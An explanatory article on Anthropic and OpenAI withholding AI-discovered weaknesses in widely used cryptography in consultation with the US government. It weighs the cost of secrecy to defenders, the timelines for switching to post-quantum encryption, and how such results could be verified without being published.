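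In 1981 the NSA had to ask for manuscripts, and authors who complied gave up some of the credit their careers depended on. In 2026 the companies went to the government themselves. They earn their money from AI models, so they lose less than a professor would by not publishing a paper, and they could still announce that they had made the discovery.

It is hard to tell how free the companies were to decide otherwise, whereas authors in 1981 knew they could ignore the NSA's advice. The companies describe "close consultation", and neither they nor officials have mentioned an order. But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and on 5 December the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded AI companies that they had promised to act responsibly in what he called the White House Accord.

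The NSA also has mixed interests, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses and was using them, though he stresses that only people with access to classified information could say. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but he thinks the procedure favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics behind the algorithms. In December, however, the NSA publicly urged a faster switch, which encouraged everyone, including its targets, to abandon the weak algorithms. This counts somewhat against the suspicion that it wanted to preserve an advantage.

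The weakest part of the 2026 decision is that it has no end date. The companies could have promised to publish once certain systems had switched, or as soon as someone else published the same weakness. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has said it will soon release a timetable with earlier dates for retiring older algorithms. That timetable could supply an end date.

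### Will the secret last long enough?

The weak cryptography already has a replacement, post-quantum encryption, whereas OpenAI had no remedy to wait for when it withheld GPT-2. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic and that devices that update automatically will receive it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

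The remaining systems will take much longer, and the NSA warned that some may need new hardware. Commey's formula for a defenders' head start, which measures whether they finish before an adversary succeeds, shows how much this matters. Suppose that nobody ever publishes the methods and that an organisation needs four years on average to switch. If adversaries find the weakness at Commey's assumed rate of 0.95 a year, the probability that the organisation switches first is

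0.25 / (0.25 + 0.95) ≈ 0.21.

That compares with 68 per cent for defenders who need six months. Commey chose the rate for adversaries seeking a substitute for an AI model, and it may be quite wrong for a mathematical discovery. But the slower organisation would have even odds only if adversaries also needed four years on average.

Others may not need that long to find the weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the discovery did not take rare luck, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. The companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". Epoch AI's estimate of how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones also suggests a shorter wait, though the companies used unreleased models, which may be further ahead. Other researchers also know from the announcement that there is something to find.

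Both companies are strengthening their models' safeguards so that the models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This may slow people who depend on those models, but it cannot stop a foreign government that has its own mathematicians and AI. Whitehouse expects the threat to remain a matter of national security, so governments are the most important adversaries.

The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read them later. Switching to new algorithms protects future messages, but not copies that adversaries have already made. Keeping an attack secret can only postpone the harm from those copies, which may still be worthwhile if their contents lose value over time.

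### What the secrecy costs defenders

Users normally can't fix a software flaw that is kept from them. Here the advice is to adopt the post-quantum standards whichever older algorithm is weak, so organisations can start without knowing the details, which makes the secrecy less harmful.

Withholding the details still makes planning harder. An organisation with hundreds of systems cannot tell which one to replace first, or whether a stopgap would do. NIST named no algorithms in its only statement in the days after the notices, and Soghoian thinks the confidence it expressed referred to the published lattice research. He fears that frightened organisations will rush the switch without enough testing, which would cost more and could take important systems out of service. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, tried to prevent such a rush by describing the switch as a strategic priority, not an emergency.

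### Can a company prove a result without publishing it?

Outsiders currently have to take the discovery on trust. The NCSC vouched for it but has not explained how it checked. A company could offer better evidence without publishing its method, though the evidence it can offer depends on the kind of attack.

*Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a commentary on the July attacks, explains that the one on HAWK was very easy to check. It ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered keys and signed messages of their choosing. The finder of such an attack could also prove that it worked without releasing the code. Outsiders would create new keys, share only the public halves, choose messages for the finder to sign, and check the forged signatures.

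This does not work for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run, such as the one on the reduced Advanced Encryption Standard. A proof that a program such as Lean can check helps in these cases. But experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the claimed result, and anyone who reads the proof learns the method.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s, are a more general tool. Such a proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a company could use one to show that it has a program that breaks a certain cipher. But the statement would have to name the cipher, as would a public test with forged signatures, and the companies are keeping the names secret too.

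The joint statement includes no hash, the kind of digital fingerprint that Anthropic published in April. A hash would keep the name secret and could later settle who found what first. But it would not show that the weaknesses are real, because people can publish a hash of a mistaken result as easily as one of a correct result.

The most practical option is probably a confidential review by outside cryptographers, who could publish their judgement of how serious the weaknesses are. Anthropic worked with CIRG in this way on the lattice results. A similar review of the withheld findings might have prevented some of the panic in early December, provided the reviewers were free to say publicly if they thought the secrecy had gone on too long.
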